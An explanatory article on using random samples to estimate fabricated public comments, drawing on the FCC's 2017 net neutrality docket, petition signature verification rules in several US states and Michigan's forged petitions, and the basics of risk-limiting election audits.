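# Sampling audits of public comments: estimating how many participants are fabricated

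## Public comments, fabricated participants and what a sample can estimate

In a sampling audit of public comments, an official body picks submissions at random from all it has received, investigates each one picked, and uses the results to estimate how many of all the submissions use the names of people who do not exist or never agreed to comment. Officials already use samples to check ballot petitions, election results and public payments. Comments are harder to audit, partly because commenters usually do not have to prove who they are, and partly because one sender with an AI system can now submit thousands of different, plausible letters, each under a different name.

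### How governments collect comments

Most of the argument about fake comments concerns American federal agencies, which write binding regulations under powers from Congress. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, let any interested person send in "written data, views, or arguments", and explain the basis and purpose of the final rule. Agencies publish about 3,700 proposals a year, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Most agencies take comments through a shared website, Regulations.gov, though some, including the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), run their own. The file of all submissions on one proposal is its docket. Staff log the comments, often group the duplicates, pass them to subject experts and answer the main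 points when they publish the rule. *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (Balla, Bull, Dooling and colleagues, 2021) describes how an agency that typically hears from a few dozen people may suddenly hear from thousands. The Environmental Protection Agency reported more than 4 million comments on a 2014 proposal about greenhouse gases.

Legislatures collect opinion less formally, through committee hearings, written testimony, and letters and calls to members' offices. Regional regulators, city planners and, in many countries, national ministries hold consultations, where they publish a proposal and invite replies by form or email. The file of replies is a docket in the same sense, but the legal duties attached to it vary by place.

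Federal law is fairly clear that commenters need not identify themselves and that agencies therefore have no duty under the Act to verify who they are. Agencies must, however, consider substantive comments. Courts have described a significant comment as one that raises a relevant point and that, if true or adopted, would require a change in the proposal. An agency that ignores such a point may lose in court, but it can answer ten thousand copies of one letter with a single paragraph. According to Regulations.gov, "the comment process is not a vote". This is sensible because a claim that a rule would cost hospitals twice what the agency thinks is right or wrong whoever sends it.

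When GAO looked at agencies' comment forms in December 2018, the Environmental Protection Agency's had no fields for a name or address, while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's required entries for first name, last name and organisation. Federal Times (2019) quoted GAO's finding that the sites accept a comment "as long as a character or characters are entered into the required fields", and that none of them checks whether the identity is valid.

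The amount of fabrication in a docket matters because people who pay for mass campaigns evidently think the number of comments counts, and some officials act as though it does. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in Southern California, voted 7–5 against rules on gas-powered appliances. It had received more than 20,000 opposing comments, which its spokesperson described to Canary Media as an unusually high number. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, traced those comments to CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Planning Magazine credited the emails with swaying the vote, while the Los Angeles Times said only that they "may have". In the Bay Area, air district staff recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by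 a year after dozens of residents seemed to object. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reported that a software company that uses AI had sent at least 85 of those letters, and that a business-backed advocacy group had paid it.

In *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, advised agencies on processing mass and falsely attributed comments. It expressly declined to address what weight, if any, a count of supporters deserves. An estimate of how many supporters are real is useful whether or not the count deserves weight, because officials who give it none still have to decide how far to believe a commenter who claims first-hand knowledge.

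### Four things that people call fake

A comment is inauthentic if its named author does not exist or did not write, sign or authorise it. The inauthentic share is the fraction of comments in a docket, or on one side of it, that are inauthentic. People use "fake" more loosely, for at least four things, of which only misattributed comments and invented participants meet the definition.

A misattributed comment uses a real person's identity without consent. For example, a retired nurse might find her name and street address under a comment she has never seen. An invented participant is a commenter who does not exist, with a made-up name, contact details and text. The difference matters because an auditor can ask the nurse whether she submitted the comment, and she can say she did not. A message to an invented participant either comes back undelivered or reaches an inbox that the fabricator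 set up.

Someone who sends the same objection ten times has sent ten authentic comments. These repeats inflate the number of participants, a counting error that merging them corrects. They also limit what a sample can measure. Because that person has ten entries in the draw, a random sample of comments estimates the inauthentic share of comments, which may differ from the inauthentic share of participants.

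A comment can also be authentic when the commenter didn't write the text. Campaign groups have long given supporters a letter to sign, and each real person who knowingly sends it has sent an authentic comment, even if thousands of others send identical text. The same is true of a person who asks a chatbot to turn three grievances into a page of prose. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from ChatGPT's early months, points out that the Act requires only that the commenter be a "person", no matter who or what drafted the text.

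Official definitions divide comments a little differently. The Administrative Conference of the United States distinguishes mass comments (large volumes, often identical), computer-generated comments (software produced the content) and falsely attributed comments (the named people did not submit them). A single letter can fit just one of these categories or all three. The legal scholar Michael Herz coined "malattributed" for comments whose supposed senders either do not exist or did not send them, which is very close to "inauthentic". GAO's "false identity information" is broader and includes pseudonyms such as "John Doe" and "Mickey Mouse". A real citizen who signs as Mickey Mouse is hard to classify under any scheme, because the named author does not exist but an actual person holds the view. Openly anonymous comments have no named author to check. An auditor needs to decide how to treat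 both kinds of comment before drawing the sample, and should ideally report them separately.

A platform with AI features generated the Southern California emails, but the named residents may or may not have agreed to send them. According to an advocates' account published in CleanTechnica (2026), district staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written the message or knew nothing about it. If those three remembered correctly, some of the comments were misattributed. Estimating what share of the 20,000 were misattributed would require knowing how many people the staff contacted, how they chose them and how many answered.

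### The FCC's 2017 docket

Investigators have examined one docket almost completely. In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery, and it received more than 22 million comments, a record. Filing in bulk was easy because commenters could use a programming interface, which lets one computer file directly with another, as well as a web form. For this proceeding, the FCC also accepted bulk files through a dedicated file-sharing site.

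In May 2021, after a three-year investigation (ProMarket, 2021), New York Attorney General Letitia James reported that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. According to the Associated Press (Arbel, 2021), Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign for repeal that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments, or about 49 cents each. According to internal documents, the aim was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover". Half a million fake letters also went to Congress.

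These 8.5 million misattributed comments came from six lead generators, companies that collect consumers' contact details for marketers. They were supposed to recruit willing commenters with prizes such as gift cards. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* recounts that they instead fabricated the responses and attached real consumers' names. They already had names that people had typed in to enter online sweepstakes or claim rewards, according to MediaPost, and one company used details stolen in a data breach.

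Comments supporting net neutrality were fabricated too. A 19-year-old college student in California used automated software to file more than 7.7 million of them under made-up names. These count as invented participants rather than one man's repeats, because the people named on them did not exist. A further 1.6 million comments for net neutrality also carried fake names, many with mailing addresses outside the United States, and the Attorney General's office never found their source.

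The three groups account for 17.8 million comments, or about 81 percent of the docket: 39 percent from the industry campaign, 35 percent from the student and 7 percent from the unexplained group. Investigators did not tie the remaining 4.2 million or so to any fabricator, but that does not show they were authentic. Somewhat more of the fake comments supported the rules than opposed them, so an official who discarded only the industry's comments would still have had a badly distorted picture of support for the rules.

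Three of the lead generators agreed to pay: Fluent $3.7 million, React2Media $550,000 and Opt-Intelligence $150,000. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) reported later fines on companies that had supplied fake comments, some in the names of dead people. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", though it criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs.

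Investigators found their first clues in the docket itself. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* lists what had raised concern: masses of identical and near-identical text, misattributed identities, and signs of automated submission. Once a few people deny having sent a letter, an investigator can search for the same wording and find the whole batch. The Attorney General's office also set up a website where people could search the FCC's file for misuse of their names and report it. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* notes that its reporters had investigated the industry's comments in 2019, with findings similar to the later official ones. The decisive step was to go beyond the docket and examine the campaign's internal documents and the lead generators, who had copied names from lists they already held.

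The result is a tally of batches that investigators either traced to their origin or recognized as fabricated from their common features. Investigators can identify culprits this way, which they cannot do from a sample. But the tally required legal powers and took three years, and the FCC had repealed the rules long before it appeared.

### What AI changes

Language models weaken the easiest clue to follow, which is similar wording across comments. Agencies have software that groups comments by the similarity of their text, so a campaign that pastes one letter under a million names produces one large group. With a language model, the same campaign can word each comment differently. The Brookings essay warned early on that more varied comments would strain the grouping tools and add to the work of analysis. Varied wording also removes the link between one exposed fake and the rest of its batch,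 or at least makes it much harder to see.

Detecting AI-written text is a poor way to estimate how many participants are fabricated. Even a perfect detector would miscount them, because many real people draft with AI and a lead generator can submit a human-written letter for a fabricated participant.

The safeguards on Regulations.gov, the main federal website, do not solve the problem either. Its web form uses a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell humans from programs. Organisations that file through its programming interface need a key, which the government can revoke, and may submit at most 50 comments a minute and 500 an hour. Those limits protect the system from collapse, but they still allow 12,000 comments a day, so someone using a single key without interruption could submit 200,000 comments in about 17 days. Neither the CAPTCHA nor the key establishes that the named commenters exist. A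 regulator that takes comments by ordinary email may have even less protection.

The Brookings contributors also considered that officials who can no longer tell honest comments from malicious ones may come to assume that any comment could be fake and discount them all. They thought this avoidable, and noted that the Act does not let agencies dismiss all comments in that way. With an estimate of the inauthentic share, officials could at least judge how much suspicion a particular docket deserves. A share of 2 percent calls for a very different reaction from one of 80 percent, and officials have no obvious way to tell the two apart by reading the letters.

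### What a random sample can estimate

An auditor starts with a sampling frame, the list of submissions from which the sample is drawn. A computer then picks a simple random sample of *n* submissions, meaning that every possible set of *n* is equally likely to be chosen. The auditor investigates each comment in the sample and finds that *x* are inauthentic. The estimate of *p*, the true share of inauthentic comments on the list, is then *x*/*n*.

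Another draw would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error measures how much such estimates typically vary from one sample to the next:

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

Unless the sample is very small or the true share is close to zero or one, about 95 percent of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. The auditor does not know *p*, so uses the estimate in its place to calculate the standard error. The auditor then reports a 95 percent confidence interval, which runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. The 95 percent means that if many auditors drew their own samples from the same docket, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true share.

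Turned around, the formula gives the sample size for a chosen margin of error *m*:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

Suppose the true share is 20 percent and the auditor wants a margin of 3 percentage points. Then *n* = 3.84 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.03², or about 683. If 137 of the 683 comments are inauthentic, the estimate is 20.1 percent and the interval runs from about 17 to 23 percent.

The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the docket, which surprises most people. If 20 percent of the comments are inauthentic, each draw has a one in five chance of hitting one, however long the list is, so the uncertainty depends on how many draws the auditor makes. A sample that takes up a good part of the docket does a little better than the formula implies, because fewer comments remain unseen. The exact requirement is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)/*N*), where *N* is the size of the docket. This correction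 reduces the sample much only when the docket is small. The requirement is still 683 for 20 million comments and 681 for 200,000, but it falls to about 510 for 2,000.

Docket size matters again when someone converts the share into a number of comments. An interval of 17 to 23 percent means roughly 34,000 to 46,000 inauthentic comments in the smaller docket and 3.4 to 4.6 million in the larger one.

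The margin of error affects the cost of an audit more than the share of inauthentic comments does. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so cutting the margin from 3 points to 1 multiplies the sample by nine, to 6,147 comments. An even split, the most demanding case, needs 1,068 comments for a margin of 3 points. Very low shares need other methods, because an auditor who found no inauthentic comments in the sample would calculate a standard error of zero, which would appear to prove that there were none.

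The FCC's docket held 22 million comments, and the true share of fabricated ones was 81 percent. A sample of about 660 would have been enough to estimate that share to within 3 points. The sample would not have identified the student or the lead generators, but the FCC could have had the estimate before it voted.

That would have required someone to establish whether each of those 660 comments was authentic. The formulas count resolved cases, meaning comments on which the auditor has reached a verdict, and assume that every verdict is right. An auditor can check a petition signature against a voter file, but a comment may carry only a name that nobody verified, and the person may not reply when asked, as researchers who surveyed the named FCC commenters found. Mistakes also do not cancel out. In the docket with a true share of 20 percent, if the auditor catches every inauthentic comment but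 also misclassifies one authentic comment in ten, the expected result is 20 percent plus a tenth of the other 80, or 28 percent. Checking 10,000 comments instead of 683 would only narrow the interval around 28 percent.

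## How election offices check petition signatures by sample

Ballot petitions pose a problem much like that of public comments. In many American states, citizens can put a proposed law on the ballot if enough registered voters sign a petition for it, and candidates often need signatures to run. A campaign, often with paid help, submits several hundred thousand names, and officials have a few weeks to find out how many are valid. Checking every signature is slow. According to the Washington Secretary of State's *Initiatives*, a full check of Referendum 71 took more than a month. The next year the office had six initiatives, each with at least 337,000 signatures, and it checked a sample of the signatures on each.

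### From raw count to checked sample

California's county officials first count all the signatures without checking whether they are valid. If the statewide total is below the required number, the petition fails at once. Otherwise, under the statute in Counsel Stack's *California § 9030*, each county with more than 500 signatures draws a random sample of 500 or 3 percent, whichever is greater, and has 30 working days to check it. A computer picks the sample, and every signature must have the same chance of selection.

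Some offices remove visibly defective entries before drawing the sample. Oregon's rule, in Public.Law's *Statistical Sampling Procedures for State Petitions*, requires staff to remove sheets that use an unapproved form or that the circulator (the person who collected the signatures) did not certify properly, along with blank and crossed-out lines. The remaining lines are the sampling frame. New Zealand, where a petition signed by a tenth of registered voters triggers a referendum, has a similar procedure. Officials there remove signatures that lack the required information and sample only the rest, according to the statistics blog StatsChat (2013). They can count missing addresses directly, so they don't need a sample to estimate the number.

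Staff then look up each sampled signer on the voter roll. If the signer was registered at the address on the petition, staff compare the petition signature with the one in the registration record.

States treat doubtful handwriting differently. California's officials presume that a signature is genuine, according to the California Secretary of State's *Petition Processing, Signature Verification, Ballot Processing, and Ballot Counting*. They must allow for haste, age and illness, and can reject a signature only if two of them agree beyond a reasonable doubt that it differs from every one on file in "multiple, significant, and obvious respects". Oregon accepts only signatures with "obvious and predominantly matching characteristics", though it also requires a second person to review a signature before it is rejected. The same 1,000 signatures could therefore produce a higher valid share in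 California than in Oregon, and a larger sample would not close the gap.

A real person's signature can also be invalid, for example if she moved and never re-registered. Smith and Thomas report in *Estimating the Number of Distinct Valid Signatures in Initiative Petitions* that 12 to 20 percent of signatures were invalid in four petitions that Washington checked completely between 1984 and 1996. Those figures combine ineligible signers, illegible writing and forgery, so they can't be used to predict how much fabrication to expect in a docket.

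### California's worked example

The California Secretary of State's *California Code of Regulations* gives an example calculation for an imaginary County X. The raw count is 24,034 signatures, and the 3 percent sample contains 722. Officials find 516 of these valid and 205 invalid. (These add up to 721, and the regulation does not account for the remaining signature, but the calculation uses only 516 and 722.) They also find two duplicates, meaning second signatures from people who had already signed.

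The valid share is 516 / 722, or 71.47 percent. Applied to the raw count, this gives

24,034 × 0.7147 = 17,177.1, which the official rounds up to 17,178.

This figure is too high, because some voters signed twice and the sample caught only a few of them doing it. To correct it, the official works out how many signatures each sampled one stands for:

*A* = 24,034 / 722 = 33.2881

One might expect each duplicate to remove 33 signatures from the projection. Instead, the regulation multiplies *A* by *A* − 1:

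33.2881 × 32.2881 = 1,074.8

Two duplicates therefore remove 2,150 signatures, after rounding up, and the final projection is 17,178 − 2,150 = 15,028.

### Why one duplicate removes a thousand signatures

If a voter signed twice, officials can notice only if both signatures are in the sample. Each signature has a 1 in *A* chance of being drawn, or about 1 in 33, and once one is drawn, the chance of drawing the other is still very close to 1 in *A*. The chance of drawing both is therefore about 1/*A*², or 1 in 1,108. For every pair in the sample there are, on average, about 1,108 pairs in the petition, and each pair includes one extra signature.

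The officials have already made part of the correction. When they found the duplicate, they left it out of the valid signatures, which lowered the projection by *A*. The remaining correction is

*A*² − *A* = *A*(*A* − 1)

The Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Special District Handbook* calls this the "extra value" of each duplicate. In a full check, *A* is 1, so the extra value is zero. This is correct because officials have already struck out every duplicate.

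The correction is right on average. Suppose *V* different people gave valid signatures and *D* of them signed twice. The petition then has *V* + *D* signatures that look valid. On average, the sample contains (*V* + *D*)/*A* of these, and officials strike out *D*/*A*² as duplicates. Multiplying the remainder by *A* gives a projection of *V* + *D* − *D*/*A*. The duplicate correction averages *A*(*A* − 1) × *D*/*A*², which is *D* − *D*/*A*, and subtracting it from the projection leaves *V*.

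Any single sample may be far from the average, however, because the correction depends on the few duplicate pairs that officials find. Suppose County X's petition contains enough pairs for a sample of 722 to include two on average, but by chance officials find none or four. If 516 signatures are valid in each case, the projections are as follows.

| Duplicates found | Chance | Projected valid signatures |
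|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 17,178 |
| 1 | 27% | 16,103 |
| 2 | 27% | 15,028 |
| 3 | 18% | 13,953 |
| 4 | 9% | 12,878 |
| 5 or more | 5% | 11,803 or fewer |

A count that averages two has a standard deviation of about √2, or 1.4. Each duplicate pair changes the projection by 1,108 signatures in total, so the duplicates give it a standard error of about 1,570. Uncertainty about how many of the other signatures are valid contributes only about 400, so the two duplicates among the 722 signatures account for roughly 94 percent of the variance.

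The standard error from duplicates is about *A*√*D*, or (*N*/*n*)√*D*, where *N* is the raw count and *n* the sample size. Doubling the sample halves this error, but reduces the error in an ordinary proportion by only 29 percent.

### Accept, reject or check everything

The simplest rule would be to accept a petition if the projected number of valid signatures reaches the requirement and reject it otherwise. ACE Project's *Notes on Nominator Validity Sampling for Elections* considers this rule for nominations and identifies a problem with it, which is that the count of invalid signatures comes from a random sample. A petition with exactly enough valid signatures would fail about half the time, depending on which signatures were sampled.

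In California, a petition fails if the projected number of valid signatures is below 95 percent of the number needed and qualifies if it is above 110 percent. Between those thresholds, the Secretary of State orders a full check, which counties have 60 working days to complete, according to Public.Law's *Elections Code section 9031*. Counties can stop early once they have verified enough signatures statewide. Ballot Access News' *California Initiative to Vastly Expand Number of State Legislators Fails to Qualify* describes a petition that officials checked in full. Its sponsor submitted 794,643 signatures and needed 585,407, but only 559,906 were valid, or 95.6 percent of the requirement.

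The buffer protects large petitions better than small ones. Suppose County X's petition stood alone and needed 15,000 valid signatures, and it actually had 15,028. According to the table above, it would qualify on the sample if officials found no duplicates, go to a full check if they found one or two, and fail if they found three or more. The chance of a wrongful failure would be about 32 percent. For a statewide petition with 794,643 signatures, a 3 percent sample and a duplicate rate of 2.5 percent, the standard error is about 5,200, while the gap between 95 and 100 percent of the requirement is more than 29,000. A petition of that size with enough valid signatures would practically never fail on its sample.

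Under the Washington State Legislature's *Random sampling procedure*, officials calculate the safety margin from the sample itself. Suppose an initiative needs 241,153 signatures and has 337,000, and a 3 percent sample of 10,110 includes 1,700 invalid signatures.

1. The official takes the square root of the invalid count and multiplies it by 1.5, as an allowance for sampling error. Here that is 1.5 × √1,700, or about 62.
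2. Adding the allowance to the invalid count and dividing by 0.03 gives an upper limit of about 58,700 invalid signatures in the whole petition.
3. Subtracting both that limit and the requirement from the raw count leaves about 37,100. The petition could contain this many duplicate pairs and still qualify.
4. A petition with 37,100 pairs would put about 0.03² × 37,100, or 33.4, of them in the sample.
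5. The official subtracts 1.65 × √33.4 from 33.4, again to allow for chance, and gets 23.9.

If the sample contains 23 pairs or fewer, the petition qualifies. If it contains 24 or more, staff check every signature.

The allowances use square roots because a count of chance events typically varies by about its own square root. Both make it harder for the petition to pass, since the official first assumes more invalid signatures than estimated from the sample, then requires clearly fewer pairs than the petition could have and still qualify. With these numbers, a petition one signature short would pass in only about 3 percent of samples. A petition with a comfortable surplus passes easily, because at the duplicate rates in the four fully checked petitions, a sample this size would contain roughly 6 to 17 pairs.

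Under this rule, officials cannot reject a petition because of a bad sample until they have done a full check. This makes sense because voters still decide on the measure if officials wrongly accept a petition, but a wrongful rejection may keep it off the ballot until another election. The drawback is that staff may have to spend weeks checking a petition that was already clearly hopeless from the sample.

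In Oregon, staff first check 1,000 signatures and can accept the petition on those alone. If they can't, they enlarge the sample to at least 5 percent of the signatures and apply the formula to the combined results. This is a modest form of the sequential stopping that election auditors use. A petition that falls short on the combined sample fails, although its sponsors may submit more signatures if the deadline has not passed. The rule is stricter for the larger county petitions, which officials may not reject unless two separate samples both show too few signatures (LegalFix, *Section 250.215*, 2019).

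### How accurate the projections are

The four Washington petitions are useful for testing estimators because they were checked in full, so the correct results are known. They had between 162,324 and 231,723 signatures, of which 2.0 to 5.6 percent were duplicates. Smith and Thomas used the complete results to calculate how different estimators would have performed on samples of 3, 5, 10 and 20 percent.

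Samples of 3 percent would have contained only 4 to 11 pairs on average. The simple estimator, which multiplies the number of pairs by *N*(*N* − 1)/*n*(*n* − 1), had a typical error of 1.4 to 2.6 percent of the true number of valid signers. With 10 percent samples, the error fell to 0.5 to 0.8 percent. It falls much faster with sample size than the error of an ordinary percentage would, as the formula *A*√*D* implies. For a 3 percent sample of the 1984 petition, the formulas given earlier predict a standard error of about 2,300 signatures, and Smith and Thomas' result works out to 2,307. Duplicates again cause about nine-tenths of the variance.

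The simple estimator is also biased against the petition, by 0.1 to 0.3 percent at that sample size. Someone who signs three times creates three possible pairs but only two surplus signatures, so the estimator removes slightly too many signatures.

The statistician Leo Goodman published an unbiased estimator in 1949. It gives separate weights to people who appear in the sample twice, three times, four times and so on. The higher weights become enormous and alternate between positive and negative. One of the Washington petitions included a person who had signed twelve times, and because of that person the unbiased estimator's typical error on a 3 percent sample was more than 6,000 times the true number of signers. The estimator is right on average only because very rare, absurd estimates balance the ordinary ones. Smith and Thomas concluded that for samples of up to 10 percent it was hard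 to improve much on the simple estimator.

That conclusion depends on how people repeat themselves, which Hedderley and Haslett, in *The Accuracy of Estimators of Number of Signatories to a Petition*, tested by simulation. They built six artificial petitions, with either 100,000 or 250,000 signers. In each, 95 percent of people had signed once, and the petitions differed in what the other 5 percent did:

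- In the "singles-and-doubles" petitions, all of them had signed twice.
- In the "geometric" petitions, 95 percent of them had signed twice, 95 percent of the remainder three times, and so on, up to five times. The Washington petitions look roughly like this.
- In the "uniform" petitions, they were equally likely to have signed two, three, four or five times.

A computer then drew 500 samples from each petition at each of three sampling fractions and compared the estimates with the known number of signers. The results for 100,000 signers and a 5 percent sample were as follows.

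| Petition | Simple estimator: average shortfall | Simple estimator: typical error | Unbiased estimator: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singles-and-doubles | 67 | 1,347 | 1,347 |
| Geometric | 207 | 1,456 | 1,853 |
| Uniform | 9,657 | 10,063 | 27,975 |

For the first two petitions, both estimators are accurate to within a couple of percent. For the uniform petition, the simple estimator misses nearly a tenth of the signers on average, and it is still about 3,000 short with a 20 percent sample. The unbiased estimator is also unreliable for this petition, and one 5 percent sample produced an estimate of minus 166,200 people. The simple estimator's 95 percent confidence intervals were narrow, and for the uniform petitions they contained the true number in at most 7 percent of samples.

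Hedderley and Haslett also tested what happens when some signatures are ineligible. Estimating their number added noticeably to the overall error for the more ordinary petitions. The two estimates are slightly correlated, but allowing for this changed the standard error by less than one signature, so officials can ignore the correlation.

In practice, officials don't know which kind of petition they have. In one New Zealand petition with 252,336 signatures, a sample of 28,704 contained 201 people who appeared twice and two who appeared three times. These low counts are reassuring, but many different patterns of repetition could have produced them. Hedderley and Haslett found no estimator that was best in every case. They suggested calculating several and trusting the verdict if all agree. Otherwise, they suggested running more simulations, enlarging the sample or checking every signature.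 *The sampling distribution of the W estimator* (Eakin and Whiteside, 2016) describes a newer formula that did better than the simple one in the cases examined, though under certain restrictions.

### Forged sheets in Michigan

These checks assume that staff can recognise a bad signature. In 2022, Michigan's election officials faced forgery on a scale they had not seen before. The Michigan Bureau of Elections' *Staff Report on Fraudulent Nominating Petitions* (2022) attributed at least 68,000 invalid signatures, across ten candidates' petitions, to 36 paid circulators. The going price for a signature had reportedly risen from $5–$7 to $20. PBS's *Michigan election bureau says two leading Republican candidates for governor filed fraudulent* (2022) reported the bureau's finding that five Republican candidates for governor, including two leading contenders, did not have enough valid signatures.

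Michigan was not sampling these petitions at the time. Staff first did a "face review", checking every sheet for missing details such as dates and addresses. They then considered challenges from opponents, but only if there were enough challenged signatures to affect the result. Neither step involved looking up every signer. A forger who fills in every box is likely to go undetected under this system, and many of these sheets were suspiciously complete.

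Staff saw signs of fabrication when they looked at the sheets together. Many had no folds, scuffs or rain damage, although people had supposedly passed them around outdoors. On some sheets, the same handwriting recurred from line to line. On others, a group had apparently passed the sheets around a table, each person signing one line per sheet so that the writing would vary. When staff checked the names against the voter roll, they found people who had died or moved away years before, which suggested that the circulators were copying an old mailing list.

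The figure of 68,000 is partly an extrapolation. Staff set aside every sheet from the suspect circulators, checked a selection of the signatures for each circulator and candidate, found none valid, and subtracted every signature on those sheets. Because they chose which signatures to check deliberately rather than at random, no formula gives the margin of error. The evidence is still strong. The Michigan Bureau of Elections' *Petition Sheets Showing Clear Indications of Fraud* (2024) states that staff had reviewed thousands of these signatures without finding a valid one, and that they took circulators off the list if any of their signatures were valid.

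A random sample would probably have worked for estimating the totals. James Craig, a former Detroit police chief running for governor, needed 15,000 valid signatures. The bureau counted slightly fewer than 10,200 valid signatures on his petition and over 11,100 invalid ones, Talking Points Memo reported. A random sample of 750 would have given an estimate of about 10,200 valid signatures, give or take 760. Craig would still have fallen far short, and staff would have had to look up only 750 names.

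But that calculation takes for granted that staff would have spotted every forgery in the sample. Had they accepted 43 percent of the invalid signatures as genuine, the projection would have reached 15,000. This is where the method breaks, and it could break in this way under a lenient standard. A forger who copies a current voter's name and address passes the check against the roll, so everything rests on the handwriting. California's presumption that a signature is genuine is fair to voters with shaky hands, but it also helps a competent forger. Staff who look at one sampled signature in isolation also lose the best evidence they had in 2022, which was the resemblance between lines on the same sheet. They can recover it by examining the whole sheet whenever they draw a signature from it. (Drawing whole sheets instead of single signatures would be easier, but forgeries come in groups, which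 makes such a sample less precise.)

As in the FCC case, a sample would not have identified the culprits. Officials found the 36 circulators by sorting the sheets by who had collected them.

Michigan has since adopted samples of 750 signatures for statewide candidates. In 2024, eight candidates for the US Senate submitted a total of 210,127 signatures, and staff needed to examine about 6,000. That year's forgers seem to have adapted, alternating forged signatures with valid ones on many sheets. This defeats officials who reject whole sheets or all of one circulator's work, but it doesn't affect a random sample. The Michigan Bureau of Elections argued in its 2024 memo that any fraud in a petition is "reflected proportionately in the sample". That is true of the signatures drawn, but it holds for the final estimate only if staff catch the forgeries among them.

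The bureau noted that sampling also led opponents to challenge fewer signatures, since only the sampled ones mattered. In the 2026 race for governor, a challenger claimed that many of the sampled signatures for Congressman John James were fakes, according to Michigan Public's *GOP's James, Johnson survive signature challenges, will appear on ballot* (2026). Officials could respond by checking the 750 signatures in the sample. James qualified, as did the businessman Perry Johnson, whom the 2022 scandal had kept off the ballot. A third candidate did not qualify.

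Staff findings do not always settle whether a petition qualifies. Jackson reported in *Elections staff* (August 2026) that the bureau's staff thought a petition for stricter voter ID rules had probably fallen short of the 446,198 valid signatures it needed, although its sponsors had submitted more than 700,000. The state board split 2–2, which kept the measure off the ballot, and the sponsors took the case to the US Supreme Court with the *Application for an Emergency Injunction Pending Appeal by September 3, 2026* (Americans for Citizen Voting – Michigan, 2026).

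### Applying the method to comments

An auditor of comments can use the same projection, because multiplying a sample share by a total works for any list sampled at random. Oregon's screening is useful too, since an auditor can recognize blank and openly anonymous submissions without investigating them, count them across the whole docket, and sample the rest.

The duplicate correction is less useful for dockets, because a docket is usually a computer file and software can count exact repeats in all of it, with no need for a multiplier of a thousand. The correction might help with repeats that only an investigation reveals, such as one person writing from several email addresses under different spellings of her name. Even then, it works only if nearly everyone who repeats does so once. That is usually true of petitions, but a docket may well include people who repeat many times. Someone who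 submits 1,000 comments creates 499,500 possible pairs but only 999 surplus comments, and the simple estimator, which counts pairs, would subtract hundreds of times too many.

An agency could also use a middle zone. It could decide in advance to treat a docket as mostly authentic if the estimated inauthentic share is clearly below 5 percent, warn readers about the docket if the share is clearly above 20 percent, and otherwise enlarge the sample. It would have to choose those thresholds itself, since no law sets how many authentic comments a proposal needs. The petition rules are safe because officials can settle an inconclusive sample by looking up all the other signatures. An agency that investigated every comment in a docket might still be unable to determine whether many of them were authentic.

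Public comments have no roll of eligible participants and no signatures on file to compare. Anyone may comment, including foreigners, children and companies, so a name missing from the voter file doesn't show that a comment is fake, and a match is only weak evidence that it is real. The broadband industry's 8.5 million fake comments to the FCC used real consumers' names, many of which an auditor could have matched to actual people. Handwriting might have exposed these fakes on a petition, but the comments were typed. If an auditor had accepted every comment whose named author existed, and had caught all the other fakes, the estimated share of fake comments in that docket would have been about 42 percent instead of 81. To find the rest, the auditor would have had to ask the people named whether they had sent the comments.

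## How risk-limiting election audits decide when to stop

Petition officials mostly fix their sample size before they look at a signature, but election auditors can let it depend on what they find. They draw paper ballots at random and stop once the ballots are strong enough evidence that the reported winner really won. If the evidence never gets that strong, they count every ballot by hand. An auditor of comments has good reason to let the sample size vary too, since each comment may take several emails and phone calls to investigate, and investigating 50 is a lot less work than investigating 683.

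The statistician Philip Stark introduced these risk-limiting audits in 2008. No state required them when *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) explained the method to readers without statistical training. By November 2026, 16 states were using them, according to Texas officials cited in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026).

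### What the risk limit promises

The audit tests whether a hand count of all the paper ballots would produce the same winner as the machine count. Its risk limit is the largest chance that auditors stop before a full hand count when the reported winner lost. With a limit of 5 percent, a wrong result leads to a full hand count at least 95 percent of the time, whether the cause is a bug, a badly configured scanner or fraud.

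The risk limit is the maximum chance that an audit will let a wrong result stand, though people sometimes mistake it for the chance that the certified winner is wrong. If 1 in 100 reported results were wrong, audits with a 5 percent limit would let at most 5 percent of those stand, or 1 in 2,000 elections. An unlucky sample can cause a lot of unnecessary counting, but it can't overturn a correct result, because officials change the winner only after a full hand count.

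### From dice to ballots

Auditors start with a ballot manifest, a list of the batches in storage and the number of ballots in each. In an example from Lindeman and Stark, 822 ballots are stored in three batches of 230, 312 and 280, so auditors can find ballot 254 by taking the 24th ballot in the second batch. They can't draw ballots that the manifest leaves out, and the risk limit may then be wrong. Officials should therefore compile the manifest without help from the voting system they are auditing, though Verified Voting's *Orange County, CA* (2020) noted after a pilot there that this can be a challenge.

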